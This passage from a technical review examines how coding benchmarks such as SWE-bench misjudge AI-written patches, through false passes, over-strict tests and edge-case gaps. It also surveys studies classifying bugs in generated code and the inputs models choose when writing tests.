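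The test writers also received different amounts of information. UTBoost gave its model no examples of wrong fixes, SWE-ABS supplied the human fix and a few invented wrong ones, and PatchDiff supplied the patch being checked. PatchDiff flagged the largest share of patches even though its test writer, GPT-4o-mini, was the weakest of the three, so knowing which mistake to look for seems to help a great deal.

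### What maintainers would merge

These studies test whether a patch behaves correctly. Maintainers deciding whether to merge a patch into the main version of the software also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how much difference this makes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects: pytest, the documentation tool Sphinx and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

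The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They would have merged only 68% of these, so a refusal is weak evidence that a patch is bad. METR allows for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. With this correction, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points below the scores from SWE-bench's tests, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that even after the correction, maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

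The half that maintainers refused includes more than false passes. Maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal, and METR sorts these into three kinds: the patch doesn't resolve the issue or contains bugs, it breaks other code, or its code quality is poor. Only the first two are false passes. METR charts the split for each model but doesn't state the percentages. It reports that the main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was that many patches went from failing the tests to being refused only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker in quality than Anthropic's models.

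METR acknowledges that the comparison also disadvantages the models. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after reviewers comment on it. The reviewers also could not run the project's automated checks. The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap may reflect that person's strictness.

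### Empty, missing and boundary inputs

Only SWE-ABS counts edge-case failures. Of the 100 rejected patches it classifies, six have boundary errors and one has an off-by-one error, compared with 47 with wrong logic and 35 with incomplete fixes. In slides for a conference later in 2026, Yu, Cao and colleagues revise the number of boundary errors to 12, a group that includes off-by-one errors and mishandled null or empty inputs. They also list 13 type mismatches, some of which involve confusion between None and other values.

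Edge cases thus account for about an eighth of the failures, or at most a quarter if every type mismatch counts as one. The true share could be higher, because the paper describes incomplete fixes as handling the main case but overlooking edge conditions. Sorting the failures also took judgement, and the people who did it had an agreement score of 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

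One of the boundary errors involves an empty tuple, which Python writes as `()`. A Sphinx function turns parsed code back into text, and it should write `A[1, 2]` without parentheses around `1, 2`. The human fix drops the parentheses unless the tuple is empty. One agent's patch always dropped them, so `A[()]` became `A[]`, which isn't valid Python. The original tests didn't include an empty tuple.

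The other three studies give no such count, though UTBoost's main example involves missing data. The charting library seaborn has a function that fits a curve to two columns of numbers, x and y, and the task was to make it handle missing values. An agent from IBM removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. The original test had missing values in both columns, and the patch passed. Yu, Zhu and colleagues added a test with missing values only in x, and the patch failed. If the columns have the same number of missing values but in different rows, the patch raises no error and the function pairs x and y values from different rows.

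Agents sometimes handle more edge cases than the human developer did. Of the 77 patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected, 13 differed from the human fix because the agent had added code for extra situations, such as an input of 0. Another of their examples involves a function in the algebra library SymPy that converts tuples to text. A tuple with one element needs a comma, as in (1,). The human fix adds a comma to every tuple, so the empty tuple becomes (,), which isn't valid Python. The agent's patch adds the comma only to one-element tuples and correctly leaves the empty tuple as (). A test whose expected answer came from the human fix would reject the agent's patch.

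## Tests that reject correct code

An edge-case test can reject a good program even when the test's expected answer is defensible, because the task may not specify what the answer should be. The main objection to adding such tests is that they may record a reasonable choice as a bug.

Suppose a task says only "return the average of a list of numbers". For the empty list, a programmer could defend at least four results:

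| Result for [] | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| An error | The average doesn't exist, and Python's own statistics module raises an error | The program stops unless the caller handles it |
| None | It plainly means "no answer", like the NULL that databases return | Later arithmetic on it fails |
| NaN ("not a number") | NumPy, the standard numerical library, returns it | It can pass through later calculations unnoticed |
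| 0 | Totals and charts keep working | It looks like a real average of 0 |

Suppose a model writes 100 programs that all average non-empty lists correctly. On [], 70 raise an error, 20 return 0, 5 return None and 5 return NaN. If the benchmark adds a test that expects 0, the model's score falls from 100% to 20%. If the test expects an error, the score falls to 70%. Either way, the new score only measures how often the model and the test author made the same choice. A test that expects NaN and uses a plain equality comparison can fail all 100 programs, because NaN doesn't equal itself.

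Sometimes the task description leaves the required behavior unclear, but the surrounding code settles it. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, therefore consider a test fair if it accepts every correct fix that a competent developer on the project might reasonably write after reading the task but not the tests.

One of their unfair tests resembles the empty-average example. A date field in Django crashed when someone submitted an extremely large year, and the only change requested in the issue was to stop the crash. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". The field already returns other invalid dates as submitted, so a developer could sensibly do the same here, but that fix would fail the test.

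### OpenAI's two audits of SWE-bench

For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 developers read 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings and treated 2 or 3 as serious. By that rule, 61.1% of the tasks had potentially unfair tests and 38.3% had underspecified descriptions. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks for these or other reasons.

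OpenAI calls this filter probably overzealous, since one developer's objection was enough to remove a task. If the three developers judged independently and each objected to the tests in just 27% of tasks, 61% of tasks would get at least one objection. Aggarwal and Hu found 112 dropped tasks where all three developers considered the tests unfair and saw no other serious problem. That is about 7% of the 1,699 tasks, but it excludes those with both unfair tests and a vague description. The true share is between 7% and 61%.

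In one dropped task, a scikit-learn user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. To pass, a fix must warn that the setting is deprecated, using the exact words the developers chose in a pull request discussion that the agent never sees. With such tasks gone, GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2%. Verified also has a larger share of easy tasks, but OpenAI found that scores rose among tasks of similar difficulty too.

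The screening missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced details of the implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. The 82 tasks are 16% of the full 500, but the engineers reviewed only tasks that the model had struggled with.

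In one of these tasks, a SymPy function that solves equations in modular arithmetic missed an edge case, the solution x = 0. The human developer's pull request fixed this and two other issues, and its tests check all three, but the task description mentions only the missing solution. Models often fixed that correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

OpenAI's second reason was contamination. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the human fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks. A model that has memorized the fix is more likely to pass strict tests, because it can supply details that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning mentions that Django added such a parameter around version 4.1. An unfair test can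 therefore lower one model's score more than another's.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark as well and withdrew the advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. In separate reviews, a researcher working with AI agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set), and engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

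A model can still pass a broken task. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the problem the engineers chose most often was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The best score at the time was 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 70% are sound, so the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The tests could have been weak, or the model could have guessed the missing details or seen the fix before.

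Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read the description and tests of every task in Verified and the public part of Pro, and counted a task as too strict only if both models did. This method flagged 23% of the Verified tasks and 35% of the Pro tasks. On tasks that people had already judged, it caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. However, those tasks were mostly clear cases, and the fair ones all came from Verified.

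They then had Claude loosen the unfair requirements in Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% now passed. When Claude loosened tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, so part of the 61% comes simply from weaker tests.

If every newly passing patch counted as correct, the top 30 agents would each gain 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. This is an upper bound. SWE-ABS's stricter tests lowered much the same agents' scores by about 15 points on average. TRAE with the Doubao model lost first place under SWE-ABS's tests. In Aggarwal and Hu's slightly later list, it would rise from third to first under the looser tests. Nobody has applied both corrections together, so its proper rank is unknown.

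None of these audits counts how many disputes concern an empty or invalid input. The closest breakdown is for SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built like SWE-bench. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, used models to find suspicious checks in its tests and write a different fix that still followed the issue. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), the tests rejected a fix that the models judged reasonable. About half of these cases involve behavior not requested in the issue, a group that would include unspecified edge cases. Unstated names, exact wording and arbitrary design choices each appear in about a fifth of the cases. Over-strict testing therefore extends well beyond edge cases, and leaving them out of the tests would not solve the problem. The 55% may be somewhat high, since two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspicious checks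 and agreed on only 33.

SWE-Gym's tests also accept bad patches. At least 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed on the audited tasks were wrong.

### When the two errors cancel

Over-strict tests lower a score and weak tests raise it. As before, let c be the share of a model's programs that are correct and f the share that are false passes. Let r be the share that are correct but rejected. Then

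reported score = c + f − r

The score is too high when f is larger than r, and too low when r is larger. Here are two models that have each written 100 programs:

| Model | Correct | False passes | Correct but rejected | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 8 | 2 | 66 |
| B | 64 | 2 | 8 | 58 |
| Average | 62 | 5 | 5 | 62 |

The errors cancel exactly on average, so someone who checked only the average score would find nothing wrong with the benchmark. But B appears eight points worse than A when it is actually four points better. This could happen if B handles edge cases carefully but makes different choices from the test author, while A handles them carelessly but has memorized the behavior the tests require.

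The ranking of models normally stays correct if the tests' error rates are the same for every model. Suppose the tests accept a share *a* of wrong programs and reject a share *b* of correct ones. If a share *c* of a model's programs are correct, its reported score is *a* + *c*(1 − *a* − *b*). This rises with *c* as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1, meaning the tests accept a larger share of correct programs than of wrong ones.

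Datacurve, a startup, puts SWE-bench Pro's false-positive rate at 8% and its false-negative rate at 25%. If this means the tests accept 8% of wrong patches and reject 25% of correct ones, a model with 80% correct patches would score 62%, and one with 10% would score 15%. Scores would be too high for models with fewer than about 24% correct patches and too low for those with more, and a true gap of ten points between two models would appear as less than seven.

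These rates are rough. VentureBeat reports that a language model made the judgements on 30 randomly chosen tasks. It also reports that Datacurve released the judgements alongside its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat adds the two rates and concludes that about a third of the verdicts were wrong. That conclusion holds only if both rates are shares of all patches.

### Making the tests fairer

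The most direct remedy is to state the expected behavior in the task. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* when they revised the benchmark's public tasks. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731, most often because of faults in the grading software or the test environment. In 141 tasks, the main fault was a test that required something the description didn't state.

One such task was to list the applications on a Mac, including those whose name the program can't read. For these, the description implied that the program should use the folder name, Sample.app, but the test expected Sample. None of the agents tried on the old version solved it. Once the new description required removing the .app ending, all five systems tested solved it.

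Engineers could not change a test to fit a description. For each edited description, a second engineer who had not seen the original task wrote a solution from the text alone, and the edit was kept only if that solution passed. The review took 23 engineers 404 hours, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks. Because a description can also give away too much, the engineers discarded tasks whose tests depend on how the human fix was written. Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with SWE-Gym, where only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed their checks. In one successful repair, adding a single sentence raised a small model's success on a task from zero to seven of eight attempts.

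Stating the behavior also changes what the benchmark measures. A task with the instruction "return None for an empty list" tests whether a model can follow that instruction, but not whether it would handle an empty list without being told to.

A benchmark can instead exclude inputs whose answer the task leaves open, as EvalPlus does with its input contracts. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to larger projects. Their models write tests only for what the description requires and use the reference solution to confirm the expected answers. A second model then discards any test that checks for more than the description requires. In one DeepSWE task, the reference solution handles file names that contain a colon, but the description is unclear about them, so the researchers attribute failures on those names to the description, not the agent. Even under this rule,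 they rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts across five benchmarks. False passes therefore remain even when undefined behavior is excluded, although a language model determined what each description required and may sometimes have been wrong.

Someone still has to specify which inputs are valid, and models are unreliable at this. In *CodeSpecBench*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to write two checks for each of 2,494 short programming problems, one for valid inputs and one for correct outputs. The problems came from LeetCode, a practice site, whose judging system determined which inputs were valid. Each problem had more than 200 cases on average, and a model succeeded on a problem only if its checks accepted every valid case and rejected every invalid one.

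The best model, GPT-5-mini, succeeded on 47.0% of the problems. Its checks accepted all the valid cases on 82.0% of the problems but rejected all the invalid cases on only 59.7%. Requiring checks to reject every invalid case is a harsh standard, since they rejected 95.5% of individual invalid cases on average. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best at 20.2%, but a third of its failures came from missing imports or undefined names, which have little to do with understanding the task.

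The scores combine input and output checks, so they don't separately measure how well models state valid inputs. Wrong data types and number ranges made up about half of the failed cases for the two models the researchers analysed, which suggests that inputs are a large part of the difficulty. Newer models probably do better. Checks that are too loose are the more worrying fault for a benchmark builder, because they let undefined inputs into the tests.

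Another option is to accept several answers. In one Django task, the original test requires a length limit to be the number 255 and rejects the text "255", although both produce the same web page. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened version checks the page instead. This works well when the acceptable answers have something testable in common. For the average of an empty list, a test that accepts an error, None, NaN or 0 catches very little. Loosened tests can also accept code with edge-case faults. Most of the patches that passed in Aggarwal and Hu's control came from five tasks, and in four of these, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

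Finally, a benchmark can leave undefined inputs out of the main score and report separately how programs handle them. ContractEval is in effect such a score for input checks. A separate score still needs rules, and one might be that a program must never return something that looks like a real average when no average exists. An error, None and NaN would then pass, and 0 would fail. A programmer who prefers 0 would have the same complaint as before, but about a score that fewer people quote.

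## What kinds of mistakes generated code contains

A separate score for undefined inputs is worthwhile only if models often mishandle such inputs. A pass rate doesn't show how often they do, because it counts failures without sorting them by type. Several groups of researchers have classified the mistakes in faulty programs, but their results differ a great deal, largely because they studied different programs.

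### Ten patterns in 333 failed programs

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) classifies 333 faulty Python programs written by CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex. The three models are now of historical interest, but researchers still cite the classification. The tasks came from CoderEval, a benchmark in which a model receives the opening line and description of a function from a real open-source project and must write the rest. Tambon and colleagues left out functions that depend on other code in the project, because even a programmer unfamiliar with the project would struggle with those. On the remaining tasks, the models wrote 1,997 programs that failed the tests, and the 333 are a random sample of these.

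Two researchers read each program separately and labeled its mistakes in their own words. Their labels matched for 258 of the 333 programs before any discussion. They then met to merge the labels into one list, and a third researcher settled disagreements. The last 200 programs added no new category, which suggests that the final list of ten is fairly complete for these models. The list includes syntax errors, misread descriptions, references to things that don't exist, and missed edge cases, which are labeled Missing Corner Case.

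The border between that pattern and the others is blurry. One task was to list the flags that a command-line program accepts, such as `-v`, in a single string with spaces between them. Without the part that deals with subcommands, Codex's program was:

```python
def parser_flags(parser):
    flags = []
    for action in parser._actions:
        flags.append(action.option_strings[0])
    return " ".join(sorted(flags))
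```

Tambon and colleagues labeled this a Non-Prompted Consideration, an extra that nobody requested, because the last line sorts the flags. The description doesn't specify an order, so sorting is a debatable reason to call the program wrong. The fourth line has a plainer fault. Command-line programs also accept arguments that have no flag, such as a file name. For those, `option_strings` is an empty list, and the function crashes when it looks up the first element. A count based on the program's label would miss this failure to handle an empty list.

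A larger limitation is that every program in the sample had already failed CoderEval's tests, so the sample can't be used to count false passes. It probably also understates edge-case mistakes, especially where the tests are thin, because a program that fails only on an empty string is included only if some test tries that input.

### Checks that the human version has

Comparing generated code with human code is one way to find mistakes without relying on tests. *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) did this for CoderEval's 230 Java tasks, using four open models with at most 7 billion parameters, which were small even then. Of the 920 programs generated, 651 compiled.

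They measured robustness by counting conditions, the smallest true-or-false checks in a program's `if` statements and loops, such as `length > 0`. Their index is

index = (shared + extra) / human − 1

where "shared" is the number of conditions that both versions contain, "extra" is the number that only the generated version contains, and "human" is the number in the human version. A negative index means that the generated code is less robust.

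Suppose the human version checks whether an array is null, whether its length is zero and whether a loop has reached the end. A generated version with only the loop condition scores 1/3 − 1, or about −0.67. If it also had two irrelevant conditions, it would score (1 + 2)/3 − 1 = 0, the same as the human code. The formula allows extra conditions to count for less than shared ones, but Li and colleagues gave them full weight, so the index compares how many conditions each version has, regardless of whether they check the same things.

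In the first version of the paper, on average across the models, 43.1% of the compiled programs had a negative index, 42.9% had an index of zero and 14.1% had a positive index. In the latest version, from September 2025, the negative share is 35.2%.

Li and colleagues then read 400 of the programs with a negative index. More than 90% of the shortcomings were missing conditional checks, a figure unchanged in the latest version. Null checks were missing most often. Other missing checks were for a specific value, typically an array length of zero, or for an out-of-range value. The missing checks largely concern degenerate inputs that most other studies don't count separately.

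However, the 90% is less striking because the researchers had selected programs with fewer conditions than the human version, so most of the shortcomings were bound to be missing conditions. A program that has `<=` where it needs `<` has the right number of conditions, so it would usually not have reached the readers.

A missing condition also doesn't show that the code fails. One of the tasks is to trim the spaces from each string in an array and return the result. If the array is empty, a loop over its elements runs zero times and the function correctly returns an empty array. A separate check for length zero would raise the index without changing the behavior. A null array would crash the loop, but the description doesn't mention null arrays, and the rest of the project may never pass one.

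Li and colleagues also examined how close the models came to writing the missing checks. A model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and ranks the candidates for each position. They looked at 250 programs that lacked a check. At the point where the check belonged, `if` was among the top three candidates in 69% of cases, or 63% in the latest version. They infer that the models recognize the need for a check and narrowly fail to write it. That may be right, but `if` often starts a line of Java, so the figure would be more informative alongside how often `if` ranks in the top three on lines where no check belongs.

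They used the finding to build a tool that raises the score of `if` whenever it is among the top three. With the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder model, the average number of conditions per program rose from 1.97 to 5.40, compared with 2.03 in human code. The share of programs that passed all their tests fell from 39.1% to 37.0%. With the larger DeepSeekCoder model, the number of conditions doubled and the pass rate rose from 45.7% to 47.8%. Adding conditions thus improves the index every time but has no consistent effect on test results. Many of the new conditions may be useless, or CoderEval's tests may lack the inputs that the conditions guard against.

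### Tasks that six models all failed

*Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (November 2025) tested six considerably stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 865 tasks from four benchmarks. Each model had one attempt per task. The researchers then read the programs for the 114 tasks that all six models failed. Two thirds of those tasks came from BigCodeBench-Hard, whose tasks require external software libraries. The table shows how many of the 114 tasks had each kind of mistake, and some had more than one.

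| Mistake | BigCodeBench-Hard (76 tasks) | LiveCodeBench (35) | HumanEval and MBPP (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | 35 | 31 | 1 |
| Solves the wrong kind of problem | 24 | 20 | 1 |
| Output in the wrong format | 32 | 10 | 0 |
| Edge case handled wrongly | 27 | 1 | 1 |

Edge cases contributed to 29 of the 114 failures, or about a quarter, and all but two of these were in BigCodeBench-Hard. Only one of the 35 contest problems from LiveCodeBench involved such a mistake. On those problems the models mostly failed to find a working method, so their programs would have failed even if they had handled the edge cases correctly.

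The category also covers any uncommon situation, not only zeros and empty lists. In the paper's example, a program must convert the files in a folder to another format, and one test puts some of the files in a subfolder. All six models' programs searched only the top level. A subfolder is an ordinary variant of the input rather than an extreme one, but the programs have no code to handle it.

Some of these failures come from the benchmark itself, because its tests check for requirements that its descriptions omit. In a BigCodeBench task on network addresses, this penalized careful handling of extreme values. Claude Sonnet 4's program failed because it skipped the first and last addresses of a network, which by convention no device uses, while Llama 3.3 70B's program passed because it followed the task's literal wording and went through every address. The researchers think this literalness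 helps explain why Llama failed the fewest BigCodeBench-Hard tasks of the six models, although it failed the most on HumanEval.

The 114 tasks are the hardest for these models, so the one-quarter share of edge-case mistakes doesn't represent their failures in general. Edge-case mistakes accounted for about an eighth of the rejected SWE-bench patches that Yu, Cao and colleagues classified.

### What makes generated programs crash

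*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), the largest classification, sorts 86,726 programs that didn't compile or that crashed. Seven models wrote them in C, C++, Java and Rust for 1,651 contest-style problems. Of these programs, 52,669 didn't compile, most often because of a missing import (a line that makes a library available) or mismatched data types. These compilation failures are unrelated to edge cases. The other 34,057 programs compiled but crashed on at least one test.

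The table shows the shares of some kinds of crash for the ordinary prompt, without an instruction to reason step by step.

| Cause of the crash | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside an array or other structure | 60.0% | 45.5% | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| Number too large for its type | 3.8% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 44.0% |
| Input not in the assumed format | 4.3% | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.2% |
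| Use of a null value | 2.6% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Division by zero | 4.6% | 2.3% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

Null values and division by zero, the crashes most obviously linked to degenerate inputs, account for only 3.9% of the total across the four languages. Out-of-bounds access accounts for 41%. This category includes edge-case failures, such as reading the first element of an empty list, but may also include other errors.

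A boundary mistake in code doesn't always need a boundary input to trigger it. In one Java program, a loop reads the array element two places before the current one, so at position 1 it tries to read position −1, which doesn't exist. If the loop starts at 1, the program crashes on nearly every input, and a single typical test would catch it. Nogueira and colleagues don't report how many of the out-of-bounds crashes needed an unusual input.

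The study excluded wrong answers because deciding why an output is wrong requires judgment about what the program should do, whereas a crash comes with an error message. Its data would therefore include the faulty averaging function, but not the faulty maximum function or any other silent edge-case bug, the kind users are least likely to notice.

The programming language affects whether a mistake crashes the program or silently gives a wrong answer, so the same kind of mistake can look rare in one language and common in another. When a number grew too large for its type in these tests, Rust stopped the program, which explains most of the 44% in Rust. C, C++ and Java normally carry on with a wrong number. The usual input functions in C and C++ also skip blank lines, so a program that wrongly assumes an input format may give a wrong answer in those languages but crash in Java.

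GPT-4.1-mini sorted the crashes. Its labels matched those the researchers had assigned by hand about 81% to 91% of the time, depending on the language. When an error message was vague, the model tended to label the crash as out-of-bounds access, so the share for that category may be somewhat too high. Correcting for the model's known mistakes didn't change the main trends.

The seven models are not the newest. The strongest is probably gpt-oss-120b, which had 132 crashes in Java, compared with 924 for Qwen2.5-14B. Better models crashed much less often, but out-of-bounds errors still made up between 39% and 50% of crashes for each of the seven. When the models were shown the error and tried again, they fully fixed fewer than one in ten programs with any of the common kinds of crash.

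### Comparisons with human code

A list of a model's mistakes doesn't show whether a person would have made fewer. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. Each pair has a human-written function from an open-source project and a version that a model wrote from the function's description. The models were OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder.

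The generated functions had about half as many lines as the human ones and half as much branching. This agrees, on a much larger scale, with Li and colleagues' finding that small models leave out conditions. But it is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because a function in a mature project may have gained many of its branches from years of bug reports, and its one-sentence description rarely mentions those cases. Neither a model nor a newly hired programmer could know about them from the description alone. Current models also skip checks for invalid input when a request omits the rules, as *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* illustrates.

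Improta and colleagues looked for faults with static analysis, which checks code for suspicious patterns without running it. In Python and Java, generated code had more security warnings than human code, including more serious ones. In C, human code had more of the serious warnings, mainly about unsafe use of memory. The generated C functions were shorter, which may have left fewer places to mishandle memory. Outside security, models tended to repeat simple defects, such as unused function parameters, while human code had the problems typical of old, heavily edited software.

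They also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a more recent model, on 600 tasks selected because code written for them tends to produce warnings. Its code had defects on about two thirds of the tasks and security warnings on about a third. These rates would be lower on ordinary tasks. The warnings, like Li and colleagues' missing conditions, are not observed failures, and many concern code that gives the right answer on every input.

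Other evidence favors the models. In Li and colleagues' first version, one program in seven had more conditions than the human original. Some SWE-bench agents handled situations that the human fix missed, and HumanEval's human-written reference solutions also have edge-case bugs. Human code is therefore a convenient but not very high standard for edge cases.

Existing projects have plenty of such bugs too. *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to look for bugs in code that established projects' tests never execute. Of 130 reports that the researchers confirmed, 39 (30%) concerned input validation, boundaries or sentinels (special values such as −1 for "not found"). The sample contains only bugs that a model could find by reading untested code, so the share in the projects as a whole could be quite different.

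### Which bugs maintainers fix

None of these counts shows which mistakes matter most in practice. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) addressed this question by studying the bugs that maintainers choose to fix. It collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Coding agents using ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, then searched the same old versions for bugs. Because the agents were searching existing code rather than writing it, the results don't show how often models make each kind of mistake.

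The two sets of bugs barely overlapped. The best agent run found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed, and in no run did more than 8.1% of the agent's findings match one of them. Most of the other findings were still real bugs. A panel of models had to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input, and it confirmed 84% of the findings that matched no fix. Paina and colleagues sorted the bugs into 33 types, and three of the largest differ clearly between the two groups:

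| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled degenerate value | 9.1% | 13.9% |

About one in eleven of the maintainers' fixes, 222 in all, dealt with degenerate values, such as empty lists or zeros. Maintainers fixed twice as many bugs in which the program had no code for a kind of input it was supposed to accept. The subfolder that six models ignored would be an example of such an input. Adding only empty lists and zeros to a test suite therefore tests for the smaller group of bugs. Agents reported an average of 674 degenerate-value bugs per run, three times as many as maintainers fixed.

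The shares don't establish that most of those 674 bugs are harmless, because they count every bug once, whether it misaligns a label or destroys a file. Maintainers may also leave a bug unfixed because they haven't heard of it or don't have time. Paina and colleagues argue that lack of time can't be the only reason, because the unfixed bugs differ in type from the fixed ones.

That reply addresses maintainers' lack of time but not their lack of awareness. Maintainers often learn of bugs from users, who report the ones they run into. A bug triggered by an empty or zero value may go unreported because the value is rare, which is some reason to think the bug does less harm on average. It may also go unreported because nobody notices that the program's answer is wrong. Where security is at stake, rarity offers little protection because an attacker can supply the rare input on purpose.

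The agents' higher share probably also reflects how they search. They mostly read code, which makes a division with no check for zero easy to spot. About 84% of the bugs they reported needed only a particular input to trigger them, compared with 74% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Maintainers fixed more bugs that appear only in certain environments or that someone has to see on a screen. An agent that used the software as its users do might report a different mix of bugs.

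Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, maintainers would leave more than two thirds of the agents' valid findings unfixed for at least ten years. Their dataset also includes a severity rating for each bug, from low to critical, so comparing bug types among only the severe bugs would come closer to measuring harm.

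## Experiments on who writes the tests, and from what

The agents that searched old projects for bugs reported hundreds of unhandled zeros and empty lists, so models can clearly identify such inputs as a source of trouble. If they could also write good tests, they could fill the gaps in thin test suites with little effort. A good test needs an input that exposes the fault and the correct output for that input. Models can get either one wrong, and experiments from 2026 suggest that the correct output is often harder to produce.

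### Which inputs models try

Shi, Luo and colleagues measured the inputs with a method they call BlindSpotEval. Four models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B) wrote tests for 895 complex Java functions taken from public code. Each model wrote a test for each function in four ways, ranging from a plain request to an automated tool that repairs its own tests. This gave 14,320 tests, each a whole file that can call the function many times.

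For each function, an analysis program lists the cases that a test should include. Most come from the types of the function's arguments. The program lists zero and a negative value for a number, both values for a true-or-false argument, an empty value for a string or list, and null for any argument that can be null. Other cases come from the function's code. If the function compares an argument with 10, the program lists a value below 10, exactly 10 and a value above 10.

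For example, the function `discount(code, quantity)` takes a string and a whole number, and its body checks whether `quantity < 10`. There are two required cases for `code` and five for `quantity`. A test file that calls `discount("SPRING", 12)` and `discount("", 3)` covers one of the two cases for `code` and two of the five for `quantity`, so its score is the average of 0.5 and 0.4, or 0.45. An argument counts only in its own position, so an empty `code` doesn't count toward the cases for `quantity`.

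The tests covered about 93% of the required true and false values, but only 38.8% of the empty inputs, 34.8% of the nulls and 23.8% of the negative numbers. The last three kinds make up three quarters of all required cases. The 93% is a simple average over the 16 combinations of model and method. The same kind of average for empty inputs would be about 43%, still less than half the figure for true and false values.

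How one asks makes a large difference. These are the figures for Gemini 3.6 Flash:

| Method | Null | Empty | Negative | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the tests directly | 31% | 39% | 24% | 51% |
| Plan the tests first | 62% | 47% | 33% | 71% |
| Plan, then revise after seeing which planted faults survived | 66% | 54% | 42% | 78% |

Planning doubled the share of null inputs for this model and for GPT-5.4, so models leave these inputs out partly because they write tests without planning first. Planning helped Gemma much less, and it slightly lowered GPT-5.4's share of empty inputs.

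The low figures overstate the problem for two reasons. First, the analysis program could not work out the value of 29.3% of the arguments and gave them no credit. This probably lowers the score for empty inputs more than the score for booleans, because test files often build an empty list in several steps but nearly always write `true` directly. Second, the list of required cases includes inputs regardless of whether they are valid. For a function that takes a number of seats, it requires a test with a negative number even if callers can never pass one. Some of the missing cases are therefore ones a fair test suite would leave out.

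Even so, the method finds gaps that a coverage report would miss. Shi, Luo and colleagues give the example of a function that checks whether a string is null or empty in a single `if`. One test with an empty string and one with an ordinary string execute both outcomes of the `if`, so branch coverage is complete even though neither test uses null. The gaps also appear in simple code. On 700 simple functions, tests by GPT-5.4 and Gemma again covered few of the negative and empty inputs.

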